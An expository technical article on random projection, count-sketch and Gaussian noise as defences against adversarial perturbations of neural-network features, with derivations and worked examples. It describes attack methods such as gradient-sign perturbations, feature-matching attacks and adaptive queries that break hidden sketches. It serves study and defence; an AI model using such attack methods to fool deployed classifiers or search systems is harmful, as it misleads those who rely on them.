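# Random projection and injected noise as defences against adversarial perturbation of learned features

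## Learned features, small perturbations and what a defence can promise

Random projection and noise injection are two randomised ways of making a trained model harder to fool. Random projection multiplies the numbers inside the model by a random matrix with far fewer rows than columns, which replaces a long list of numbers with a short one. Noise injection adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the input or to those internal numbers. Both methods rest on solid mathematics, but they are easy to over-credit because a theorem about ordinary inputs often fails for inputs that an attacker has picked.

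### Feature vectors and inner products

A neural network is a stack of layers. In the fully connected networks that Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The d numbers that a chosen layer outputs are the feature vector, the model's representation of the input at that layer. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what each coordinate means.

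Later computation uses the feature vector mostly through inner products. The inner product of two vectors w and x, written w·x, is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. A linear readout, the usual last step of a classifier, has one weight vector for each class. It computes the inner product of each weight vector with the features and returns the class with the highest score. Similarity search compares a query's feature vector with stored ones, which engineers often call embeddings. It ranks them by inner product or by cosine, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The squared distance between x and y also depends only on lengths and inner products, since it equals the squared length of x plus the squared length of y minus 2(x·y). A defence therefore affects a model's answers mostly through its effect on lengths and inner products.

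These geometric comparisons can be misleading, because a network can assign different classes to two images that no person could tell apart. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that computer vision researchers had come to use distance between network features to approximate how different two images look to a person.

### How tiny changes add up

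An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker chooses in order to alter the model's answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the usual formal definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example for x under a model f if the distance between x and x′ is at most ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). Some authors also require that the model classify x correctly.

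The definition depends on a measure of distance, usually the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of its largest coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε on an image means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The two norms can differ greatly in high dimensions. A change of size e in each of d coordinates has ℓ∞ norm e and ℓ2 norm e√d, which is a hundred times larger when d = 10,000. Neither norm matches what real attackers do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this kind of limit "highly limited" as a description of real threats but defend its use, arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

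Small changes to many coordinates can add up to a large change in a linear score. If every weight is +1 or −1, an attacker can add e to each coordinate with weight +1 and subtract e from each coordinate with weight −1. Each change raises the score by e, so across d coordinates the score rises by d times e. With d = 10,000 and e = 0.001, the score rises by 10, although each coordinate moves by only 0.001.

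Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation for adversarial examples in general, with the effect of a change growing with the dimension while its ℓ∞ size stays fixed. For a nonlinear network, they approximated the training loss by a linear function near the input and moved every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On logistic regression, a linear model for which this method is exactly optimal, the error rate in distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) gives the same linear explanation as a possible reason why its defence of a ranking model works.

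If the attacker instead picks each sign at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about e√d. In the example that is 0.1, compared with 10 for the chosen signs. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. A network they trained on digits with random noise of plus or minus ε in each pixel still misclassified 86.2%, whereas training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. Training on random noise therefore gives little protection against a chosen perturbation, and any useful noise defence has to work in some other way, such as by averaging many noisy answers at prediction time.

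*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes the emphasis on dimension, claiming that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between classes lies close to the data, however many dimensions the data have. For a linear score w·x, the shortest ℓ2 change that brings the score to zero has length |w·x| divided by the length of w, a formula that also underlies the treatment in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). If the scores of real inputs grow in proportion to the number of dimensions d, the attacker gains nothing from extra coordinates. But a vector of length R that points in no special direction relative to w lies only about R/√d from the boundary, and in that case high dimension does hurt robustness. The objection is therefore correct as far as it goes, because dimension matters through its effect on the distance to the boundary.

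### Perturbing the input and perturbing the features

Research on adversarial examples usually assumes, often without stating it, that the attacker changes the pixels of the input directly. A defence that operates on features has to deal with two kinds of attacker. The first can alter only the input, and so can produce only feature vectors that some permitted input maps to. The second can alter the feature vector itself, for instance by tampering with stored embeddings or with vectors in transit between machines.

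An attacker who can change only the input can still greatly alter the learned features. Anderson and colleagues describe an attack that takes an image x and a target image from another class, and searches the images within ℓ∞ distance ε of x for the one whose features at a chosen layer are closest in ℓ2 distance to the target's. The resulting image looks like x to a person, but every later layer receives features close to the target's. The attack worked against AlexNet and several other image classifiers of the mid-2010s.

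Input changes and feature changes are related through the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the layers before the features have Lipschitz constant L, an input change of length r moves the features by at most Lr. A defence that withstands every feature change of length up to Lr therefore also withstands every input change of length up to r. A defence against input changes may still fail if an attacker edits the features directly.

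A radius in feature space also means little unless the length of the feature vectors is known. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers during training, activations with no upper limit grew so large that the perturbation was negligible by comparison.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights, the defence and any random choices the designer made once and kept. A query attacker sees only the model's answers to inputs they choose, sometimes with numerical scores and sometimes as labels alone. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) considers an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the training procedure and the defence, but not the exact weights, and can train a similar model to practise on.

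Hardt and Woodruff (2012) formalise the query attack on random projection in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* The system has a hidden matrix A with k rows and d columns, where k < d. It reduces each input x to a sketch Ax, which is a list of k numbers, and a rule called the responder turns the sketch into an answer f(Ax). The attacker submits vectors one at a time, choosing each based on the answers so far, and looks for an input on which the answer is wrong.

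The word "adaptive" has two uses here. Adaptive queries are those the attacker chooses after seeing earlier answers, as in Hardt and Woodruff's setting. An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence in place. A white-box attacker can mount an adaptive attack without sending any queries.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists randomness among the things that a defence may reveal or conceal, and separates knowledge of the actual random values from knowledge of their distribution. With fixed randomness, the designer draws values once, such as a projection matrix when the system is built, and reuses them for every input. With fresh randomness, the system draws new values for each input. A white-box attacker can know the fixed values in full, but can know only the distribution of values that the system has yet to draw.

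A designer who keeps the fixed values secret has to meet two conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a legitimate secret: the defender can replace it easily, and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh noise meets both, but a single random vector that the system adds to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defence with a public algorithm and a secret-key transform between the attacker and the classifier. In its experiments, which do not cover the white-box case, the defence resists well-known attacks as long as the key stays secret.

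A hidden projection matrix is harder to extract than an added vector, but that alone does not make it safe. It can also be difficult to replace. Hardt and Woodruff observe that a system that has kept only Ax cannot compute the sketch of x under a new matrix. A database of compressed embeddings would have this problem.

Researchers judge a defence against an attacker who knows its design. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Such tests are also more informative. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box access allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence's robustness. An off-the-shelf attack may fail for incidental reasons, for example because the defence disturbs the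 gradients that the attack follows without removing any adversarial examples. The same standard applies to newer systems. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), on defences for language models that look up documents, states that a test against attacks older than the defence establishes nothing, and *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that defences which appear strong against fixed attacks become much less reliable once the attacker adapts.

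### Three guarantees, and the difference between a test and a proof

Claims about random projection and noise refer to three different guarantees. Accuracy on independent inputs means that, for any input chosen without regard to the random matrix, the answer is close to correct with high probability. Accuracy under adaptive queries means the answers stay close to correct for a limited number of queries, even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. A certified radius means no perturbation shorter than a stated length can change the prediction.

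Confusing one of these promises with another can greatly overstate what a defence achieves. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, study systems that estimate a vector's length from a sketch under a fixed hidden matrix. At constant accuracy, a good random matrix can handle a number of independent queries that is exponential in k. But about k² adaptive queries, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to force frequent errors, whatever responder the defender uses. This happens because adaptive queries become correlated with the sketch's internal randomness, as *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) explains for a related kind of sketch. A probability calculated for an input independent of A then no longer applies.

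An accurate estimate of a score also does not guarantee a certified radius, because even a tiny error can give the estimate the wrong sign when the score is close to zero. A prediction with a certified radius can still be wrong, since the radius guarantees only that the prediction is stable.

How far a robustness claim can be trusted depends on whether it rests on experiments or a proof. Experiments tend to overestimate robustness, because a better attack may succeed where every attack tried so far has failed. Proofs tend to underestimate it, because the available methods often fail to certify inputs that are in fact safe. *SoK*, a survey of certified methods (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes the two as bounding the same quantity from above and below. If attacks succeed on 30 of 100 test images and a proof covers 40, the true number of robust images is between 40 and 70. Finding the exact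 number is NP-complete, so it is infeasible in practice for large networks. Some certificates are also probabilistic, because the procedure draws random samples and may wrongly certify an input with a small probability, such as 0.1%.

Random testing cannot replace either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker searches for it. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledge that a certificate covers only the inputs that were checked and guarantees nothing about others.

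### A running example

Suppose a model produces feature vectors with d = 10,000 coordinates and classifies each vector x into one of two classes by the sign of the score w·x. Every coordinate of w is plus or minus 0.01, so w has length 1. Take a feature vector x of length 1 with a score of 0.1.

The shortest step that flips the decision moves x directly against w. A step of length 0.1 in that direction brings the score to zero, and anything longer changes the class. That step alters each coordinate by only 0.001. A step of the same length in a random direction typically shifts the score by about 0.001, a hundredth of the attacker's shift.

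To defend this model by projection, the designer draws a matrix A with k = 100 rows and 10,000 columns, stores Aw, and has the responder estimate w·x from the 100 numbers in Ax. Cohen and Stemmer's attack requires more than 40 times k, or 4,000, coordinates, so it applies to a system of this size if the system also answers questions about length.

The designer can defend against the attack by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of x. At σ = 0.1, the noise vector has a length of about 10, a hundred times that of the attacker's step. But it changes the score by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of only 0.1, because w has length 1 and the noise has the same standard deviation in every direction.

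## How a Johnson-Lindenstrauss projection distorts lengths and inner products

The natural estimate of the score w·x is the inner product of the sketches, (Aw)·(Ax). Its typical error depends on k, on the lengths of w and x and, slightly, on the angle between them, but not on the original dimension d.

### The Gaussian projection

The standard random projection is a k-by-d matrix A whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/k. Each coordinate of the sketch Ax is the inner product of x with one row of A, so it is a randomly weighted sum of all the coordinates of x.

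The estimate is right on average. For two vectors x and y, (Ax)·(Ay) is the sum of (a·x)(a·y) over the k rows a of A. Each product expands into terms a_i a_j x_i y_j. When i and j differ, the term averages to zero because the two weights are independent with mean zero. When i = j, the term averages to x_i y_i / k because a_i² has mean 1/k. Each row therefore contributes (x·y)/k on average, and the k rows together contribute x·y. Setting y = x shows that the squared length of the sketch also equals that of x on average, which is why the weights have variance 1/k.

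In any single draw of A the estimate is off by some amount. To find out how much, Tadić, Becker and Neville (2024), in *Node Similarities under Random Projections*, split one vector into a part along the other and a part at right angles to it. Suppose x and y have length 1 and inner product ρ, which is then also their cosine. Then x = ρy + √(1−ρ²) r, where r has length 1 and is orthogonal to y. The sketched inner product becomes

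ρ|Ay|² + √(1−ρ²) (Ar)·(Ay).

The quantity |Ay|², the squared length of a sketch, is an average of k squared standard Gaussians. It has mean 1 and variance 2/k, so the first term has mean ρ and variance 2ρ²/k. Because r and y are orthogonal, Ar and Ay are independent, and their inner product has mean 0 and variance 1/k. The second term therefore has variance (1−ρ²)/k. The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to (1+ρ²)/k. Scaling x and y to arbitrary lengths gives the general formula:

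variance of (Ax)·(Ay) = (|x|²|y|² + (x·y)²) / k.

When y = x, the variance is 2|x|⁴/k, so the squared length of a sketch has a relative standard deviation of √(2/k) for every x. At k = 1,000, this is about 4.5%.

### Weak similarities are lost first

Inner products are estimated less accurately than lengths, relative to their true values, because the variance depends mainly on the product of the two vectors' lengths. The error is therefore almost the same for two nearly orthogonal vectors, whose inner product is close to zero, as for two vectors of the same lengths that point in similar directions. For two vectors of length 1 with inner product 0.1 and a sketch of k = 1,000 numbers, the standard deviation is √(1.01/1,000), about 0.032, which is a third of the true value. With inner product 0.9, it is 0.043, under 5% of the true value. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the true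 value requires k = 224 when the inner product is 0.9 and k = 10,100 when it is 0.1.

The error in an estimated inner product also grows with the lengths of the vectors. Tadić and colleagues give the example of x = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, …), which are orthogonal, so their true inner product is zero. If the vectors have 2,000 coordinates and are projected to k = 100 dimensions, the estimate has a standard deviation of 100.

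The problem arises in practice with graphs, where engineers represent each node by a row of a large matrix of links and compress the rows by random projection. One experiment used a graph of links between Wikipedia pages, with k = 256, and compared the ten nodes that the compressed vectors ranked as most similar to a given node with the correct ten. Ranking by inner product was very inaccurate for nodes with many links when the rows were normalised to sum to 1, and for nodes with few links when they were not. Ranking by cosine remained accurate in both cases.

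Dividing by the lengths of the sketches removes the part of the error that comes from misjudging those lengths. For large k the sketched cosine has a standard deviation of about (1−ρ²)/√k. This is a great improvement for similar vectors and almost none for dissimilar ones, as the values for k = 1,000 show:

| True cosine of two unit vectors | Standard deviation of the sketched inner product | The same, relative to the true value | Standard deviation of the sketched cosine |
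|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.043 | 5% | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 7% | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 32% | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 316% | 0.032 |

Normalising does not help a two-class linear classifier, which uses only the sign of the score, because dividing by a positive number does not change the sign. Tadić and colleagues derive the exact probability that projection reverses the sign of an inner product. For positive ρ, it equals the probability that a variable following Student's t-distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails) with k degrees of freedom exceeds ρ√k/√(1−ρ²).

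In the running example, w and x have length 1 and the score is 0.1. With k = 100, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.1, as large as the score, and the formula gives a 16% chance that the projected model puts x in the wrong class with no attacker present. At k = 1,000, the chance falls to about 0.08%. The cosine between w and x is also the distance from x to the class boundary divided by the length of x, so projection is most likely to misclassify the inputs that a short perturbation could already flip.

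The same formula gives the probability that projection reverses the ranking of two stored vectors. A vector u outranks v for a query q when q·(u−v) is positive, so the probability of a reversal depends on the cosine between q and u−v. For example, if all three vectors have length 1, the two scores are 0.5 and 0.4, and u and v are at distance 1, then that cosine is 0.1 and the chance of a reversal is again 16% at k = 100.

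### The lemma for n points

These calculations concern one pair of vectors. A database or a test set contains many pairs, and the designer wants all of them to come out right under the same matrix. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that this takes surprisingly few dimensions. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give a version with an explicit constant. Take any n points in d dimensions, any ε between 0 and 1, and any whole number k with

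k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

Then some map f to k dimensions changes every squared distance between two of the points by a factor between 1−ε and 1+ε:

(1−ε)|u−v|² ≤ |f(u)−f(v)|² ≤ (1+ε)|u−v|².

For n = 10,000 points and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 36.84 and the denominator 0.00467, so k must be about 7,900. The distances themselves are then within about 5% of their true values. The number of points matters little, since squaring n to 100 million only doubles k. Reducing ε has a much larger effect, raising k from about 440 at ε = 0.5 to about 742,000 at ε = 0.01. For feature vectors with 10,000 coordinates, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 on 10,000 points therefore saves only a fifth of the storage.

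The proof has two steps. The first is a concentration bound, a proof that a random quantity is rarely far from its mean. A linear map sends the difference u−v to the difference of the projected points, so it is enough to study the length of one fixed vector. Dasgupta and Gupta project onto a random k-dimensional subspace and rescale. The projected length has the same distribution if the vector is random and the subspace is fixed, so they can take a random unit vector and consider the share of its squared length in its first k coordinates. The average share is k/d. The probability that the share falls below (1−ε) times the average is at most exp(−kε²/4), and the probability that it exceeds (1+ε) times the average is at most exp(−k(ε²/2−ε³/3)/2). With k as in the lemma, each of these is at most 1/n².

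The second step is a union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several bad events is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of points, and each pair fails with probability at most 2/n², so the probability of any failure is at most 1 − 1/n, and a good map must exist. Because the tail is exponential, a modest increase in k offsets a huge increase in the number of pairs, so k grows only with the logarithm of n.

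For 10,000 points, a success probability of 1/n is only 0.01%. Dasgupta and Gupta propose drawing a new random map until one works, which is possible when the designer has all the points and can check them. By the same two bounds, raising k from about 7,900 to about 9,900 gives a 99% chance of success on the first draw.

A Gaussian matrix is simpler and gives nearly the same map as projection onto a random subspace, because its rows are almost orthogonal to one another in high dimensions. Dasgupta and Gupta note that a matrix of random signs, +1 or −1 with suitable scaling, gives the same bound on k as their subspace. Count-sketch simplifies the matrix further by making most entries zero.

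### From distances to inner products

The lemma is about distances, but rearranging the formula for a squared distance gives inner products: 2(x·y) = |x|² + |y|² − |x−y|². If the designer includes the origin among the n points, the lemma also covers the lengths |x| and |y|, which are distances from the origin. Each of the three terms on the right is then off by at most a fraction ε of itself, and the error in x·y is at most

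ε(|x|² + |y|² + |x−y|²)/2.

For unit vectors this is at most ε(2−ρ), and so never more than 3ε. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, use the slightly looser figure of 4ε. The error is additive, so it does not shrink as the inner product shrinks. For two unit vectors with inner product 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.19, nearly twice the inner product, even with 7,900 dimensions.

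Much of that pessimism comes from deriving the bound through distances, which adds up three worst cases as if they always occurred together. The variance formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.011 at k = 7,900. Bounding the inner product directly gives tighter results. In *Improved bounds on the dot product under random projection*, Kaban (2015) set out to obtain bounds for inner products that match the optimal ones already available for distances. As Tadić and colleagues restate her result, the probability of overestimating the inner product by more than ε|x||y| is at most exp(−kε²/8), and the same bound holds for underestimating it. Their own version replaces the exponent with −kε²/(4(1+ε)), which gives a tighter bound for every ε below 1.

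Kaban also showed that projection affects obtuse and acute angles symmetrically. Some earlier work had suggested that it may fail to preserve the inner product when the angle is obtuse and the inner product is therefore negative. Her bound on the probability of a reversed sign, exp(−kρ²/8), has the correct form, since it depends only on k and the cosine ρ, but it is far from tight. For ρ = 0.1 and k = 1,000, the bound is 29%, while the exact probability is 0.08%. A sketch sized by this bound would be several times larger than necessary.

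Tadić and colleagues extend their bound to all pairs among n vectors with a union bound. With probability at least 1−δ, the error is below ε|x||y| for every pair if k is at least 4(1+ε)/ε² times the natural logarithm of n(n−1)/δ. For 10,000 vectors, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, that is about 10,100 dimensions. Even the direct method therefore needs more dimensions than the 10,000 of the original feature vector, and the error it guarantees can still be as large as the score in the running example.

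Larsen and Nelson point out that preserving inner products to within an additive ε does not always preserve lengths and distances to within a factor of 1±ε. If two points are very close together, an additive error that is harmless for their inner product can be many times the distance between them.

### Whether a better map could do with fewer dimensions

The guarantee requires many dimensions, and for some sets of points no other map, including one that a neural network learns from data, can match it with far fewer. In *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014), Larsen and Nelson constructed sets of points for which no linear map improves on the lemma by more than a constant factor. Their 2016 paper extended this result to nonlinear maps for nearly all values of ε, showing that some sets of n points require a number of dimensions proportional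 to (ln n)/ε².

The proof is a counting argument that uses the additive error just described. Larsen and Nelson take the coordinate vectors e₁, e₂, … and add vectors y_S, each of which spreads its length evenly over a chosen set S of 1/(256ε²) coordinates. The inner product of y_S with e_j is 16ε if j belongs to S and 0 if it does not. A map that preserves distances shifts each inner product by at most 4ε, so a gap of at least 8ε remains, and anyone with the compressed points can recover every set S. Each of the enormously many ways to choose the sets must therefore produce a distinguishable list of compressed points, and too few dimensions do not allow enough such lists.

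The optimality result holds for the worst sets of points, and real feature vectors may need fewer dimensions. If they all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, 50 numbers represent each one exactly. The result also left a gap at very small ε, where Larsen and Nelson conjectured that ln n could be reduced to ln(2+ε²n). *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) proved that a linear map achieves this. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the logarithm drops from 9.2 to 4.6, but the constant in front of it is unspecified, so the new bound cannot be compared directly with the 7,900 dimensions above.

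Jain's map is of limited use for a defence because it is constructed from the given points. A defence must also handle unseen inputs, so it needs a matrix drawn independently of them. The distributional form of the lemma covers this case. For any single vector, a suitably drawn random matrix with on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² rows preserves the vector's length to within a factor of 1±ε with probability at least 1−δ. Larsen and Nelson cite earlier proofs that no distribution over matrices can do this with substantially fewer rows.

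### Most matrices for given vectors, no matrix for all vectors

The distributional lemma applies to a vector x that is fixed before the matrix A is drawn. For every such x, |Ax| is close to |x| with probability at least 1−δ over A. The lemma does not imply that, with probability 1−δ, a single draw of A nearly preserves the length of every x at once, which is false for every k below d.

If a matrix A has k rows and d columns, the equation Az = 0 imposes only k linear conditions on z, so its solutions form a subspace of at least d−k dimensions. In the running example, with k = 100 and d = 10,000, that is at least 9,900 dimensions. Any such z, however long, has a sketch of length zero, so x and x+z have identical sketches for every x. Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) note in *The Cost of Compression* that every sketching matrix has inputs on which it fails.

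The two facts are compatible because different vectors fail for each matrix. A vector chosen before the matrix is drawn is very unlikely to fail, and by the union bound it is also very unlikely that any vector in a long list fails. At the k of about 7,900 from the lemma, each fixed vector fails with probability at most 2 in 100 million, so one matrix preserves the lengths of any 500,000 vectors fixed in advance, within the allowed error, with probability at least 99%. Doubling k raises the number of vectors to 50 trillion. Ahmadian and colleagues give the general rule that the number of inputs grows exponentially in kε².

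A random projection can badly distort the length of a vector that depends on the matrix. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) illustrates this with a sketch that has a single row s of random signs. If x is chosen independently of s, the square of s·x equals the squared length of x on average. But if x = s and d = 10,000, the true squared length is 10,000, while s·x is also 10,000 and its square is 100 million. An attacker who knows the matrix can find such inputs directly.

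The dependence can also arise without an attacker. Woodruff and Zhou mention recommendation systems, whose users choose what to click on partly in response to earlier outputs, and optimisation methods that reuse one sketch over many steps. Learned features have a similar problem if a designer draws A first and then trains the layers that feed into it, because training adjusts the feature vectors to suit that matrix. Even ordinary inputs then produce features that depend on A, a case the lemma does not cover.

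## Count-sketch and feature hashing

A Gaussian projection is slow to apply because every coordinate of the input contributes to every number in the sketch. With k = 100 and d = 10,000, the matrix has a million entries and each projection takes a million multiplications. Count-sketch is a random projection whose matrix has a single nonzero entry in each column, either +1 or −1. It needs one addition or subtraction per nonzero coordinate, so at most 10,000 in this case.

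Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton proposed count-sketch in *Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams* (2002) as a way to find a search engine's most common queries without keeping a counter for each distinct query.

### The algorithm

The method uses two random functions. A bucket hash h assigns each coordinate i to one of k buckets, and a sign hash s assigns it +1 or −1. The designer draws both functions once and uses them for every vector.

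1. Start with k buckets, all holding zero.
2. For each coordinate i, add s(i)x_i to bucket h(i). The final contents of the buckets are the sketch of x.
3. To estimate a single coordinate x_i, read bucket h(i) and multiply its contents by s(i).
4. Repeat the first three steps with several independent pairs of hash functions and take the median of the estimates.

In the search-engine problem, x_i is the number of times query i has occurred, so each new occurrence adds s(i) to one bucket.

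Step 3 works because s(i)² = 1, so multiplying by the sign a second time restores x_i. Any other coordinate x_j in the same bucket contributes x_j or −x_j with equal probability, which averages to zero. Step 4 protects against collisions with very large coordinates, which can ruin the estimate from one table (a set of k buckets with its own hash functions). Charikar and colleagues chose the median because one ruined estimate can move a mean far but hardly affects a median.

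Here is a small example with d = 6, k = 3 and one table:

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Sign | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| x | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimate of x_i | 3 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For x, bucket 1 receives 4 − 1 = 3, bucket 2 receives 2 and bucket 3 receives nothing, so the sketch is (3, 2, 0). The sketch of y is (1, 1, −1). The inner product of the sketches is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, while the true value of x·y is 6. The estimate is 1 too low because coordinates 1 and 3 collide in bucket 1 with opposite signs, so the product of x₃ and y₁ enters as −1. The same collision causes a larger error in the squared length of x, which the sketch gives as 13 instead of 21. The squared length of y, 3, is exact because its three nonzero coordinates fall in different buckets.

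### The variance with one table

The estimated inner product is the sum of s(i)s(j)x_i y_j over all pairs of coordinates i and j in the same bucket. When i = j, the signs cancel, so these terms add up to exactly x·y. All the error therefore comes from collisions between different coordinates. If i and j share a bucket, they contribute an error of

s(i)s(j)(x_i y_j + x_j y_i),

which is positive or negative with equal probability. They share a bucket with probability 1/k, so this error has mean zero and variance (x_i y_j + x_j y_i)²/k. The errors from two different pairs are uncorrelated, because their product contains at least two signs that occur only once, and each of those averages to zero. The variances therefore add up, and expanding the squares gives

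variance = (|x|²|y|² + (x·y)² − 2Σx_i²y_i²) / k.

In the example this is (63 + 36 − 40)/3, a standard deviation of 4.4, so an error of only 1 was lucky.

The derivation requires the buckets to be pairwise independent and the signs to be four-wise independent. According to *Tensor Sketch* (Pham and Pagh, 2025), a few stored random integers are enough to generate such sign functions, so a designer never has to store the matrix itself.

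The Gaussian variance is the same expression without the last term, so one table of count-sketch never has a larger variance than a Gaussian projection with the same k. The two are usually nearly equal. In the running example, the last term is 0.0002 and the rest of the numerator is 1.01, so the estimated score varies about as much as it would under a Gaussian projection.

### Feature hashing

Larsen, Pagh and Tětek (2021) point out in *CountSketches, Feature Hashing and the Median of Three* that a count-sketch with one table is identical to feature hashing. Machine-learning engineers use feature hashing to compress inputs with very many possible features, such as the words that might occur in an email. An earlier version added the coordinates in each bucket without signs. In the worked example, this gives sketches of (5, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1) and an estimate of 7. When the entries are non-negative,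 collisions can only raise the estimate. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009) introduced random signs in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* to remove this bias.

They tested the method on spam filtering, with 3.2 million emails from about 433,000 users and 40 million distinct words. To give each user a personal filter, they added a second copy of every word tagged with the user's identifier, which makes 16 trillion possible features. With these features hashed into about 4 million buckets, the personal filters let through 30% less spam than a single shared filter when both marked 1% of legitimate mail as spam. The shared filter did about as well with 4 million buckets as with 67 million, so collisions had little effect on its performance.

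Spam filters with limited memory often ignore rare words, and Weinberger and colleagues report that spammers exploited this by misspelling words on purpose. Feature hashing assigns every word to a bucket, however rare it is.

### Rare but large errors

Two projections with nearly the same variance can differ greatly in how often they produce large errors. Suppose x has length 1, spread equally over 20 coordinates, and k = 1,000. The squared length of the sketch has a standard deviation of 4.5% under a Gaussian projection and 4.4% under count-sketch. Gaussian errors roughly follow a bell curve and reach 10% in about 2.5% of draws. Under count-sketch, a single collision changes the squared length by 10%, and any of the 190 pairs of coordinates can collide, so an error of at least 10% occurs in about 17% of draws.

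When a unit vector has only two nonzero coordinates and they are equal, count-sketch usually preserves its squared length exactly. But in one draw out of 1,000, the two coordinates collide, and the squared length comes out as 0 or 2 instead of 1. Under a Gaussian projection, the chance of an error even half that size is less than one in a billion billion.

### The ratio of the largest coordinate to the length

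These large errors arise when a few coordinates dominate, so theorems about feature hashing limit the ratio of a vector's largest coordinate to its Euclidean length. The ratio is 1 for a vector with a single nonzero coordinate and 1/√d for one spread evenly over all d coordinates.

The first such theorem, by Weinberger and colleagues, requires about 38,000 buckets and a largest coordinate of no more than 0.06% of the vector's length to guarantee an error in the squared length below 10% with 99% probability. Only vectors with at least 2.7 million coordinates can meet the second condition, so the theorem does not cover feature vectors with 10,000 coordinates.

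An earlier, stronger version of the theorem was false. It implied that a designer could reduce the error without adding buckets by splitting each coordinate into c copies, dividing each copy by √c and hashing the copies separately. Splitting preserves the vector's length and shrinks its largest coordinate by a factor of √c, but it raises the variance of the squared length after hashing towards the Gaussian value of 2|x|⁴/k. Weinberger and colleagues explain in their correction that the earlier version would have allowed 128 buckets to preserve the distances among any number of equidistant points to within 25%. This contradicts a known lower bound, which requires the number of buckets to grow with the logarithm of the number of points.

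*Fully Understanding the Hashing Trick* (Freksen, Kamma and Larsen, 2018) gives the correct trade-off up to constant factors. Let k be the output dimension, ε the permitted relative error in the squared length, and δ the permitted probability of exceeding that error. If k is at least 2/(ε²δ), count-sketch meets the guarantee for every fixed vector. If k is below some constant times ln(1/δ)/ε², it fails for some vectors, however evenly their weight is spread across their entries. Between these limits, it works for vectors whose largest absolute entry is small enough relative to their length.

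The upper limit follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large error using only the variance. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the limit is 20,000 buckets. Far fewer would not be enough for the vector with 20 equal coordinates, because the probability of a collision among its 190 pairs is about 190/k, which falls to 1% only at k = 19,000. A Gaussian projection needs at most 2,300 rows for the same guarantee. The difference grows quickly as δ shrinks, because count-sketch needs a k proportional to 1/δ and the Gaussian projection needs one proportional to ln(1/δ). For a failure rate of one in a million, the upper limits are 200 million buckets for count-sketch and 6,200 rows for the Gaussian projection.

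Evenly spread vectors need far fewer buckets. Freksen and colleagues hashed about 17 million vectors for each combination of k and ratio to estimate the constant in their formula. With that constant, 4,000 buckets are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 1% if the largest coordinate is at most 14% of the vector's length, as it is in any vector spread evenly over 50 or more coordinates. *Understanding Sparse JL for Feature Hashing* (2019) gives this as the reason feature hashing can do much better in practice than worst-case theorems suggest.

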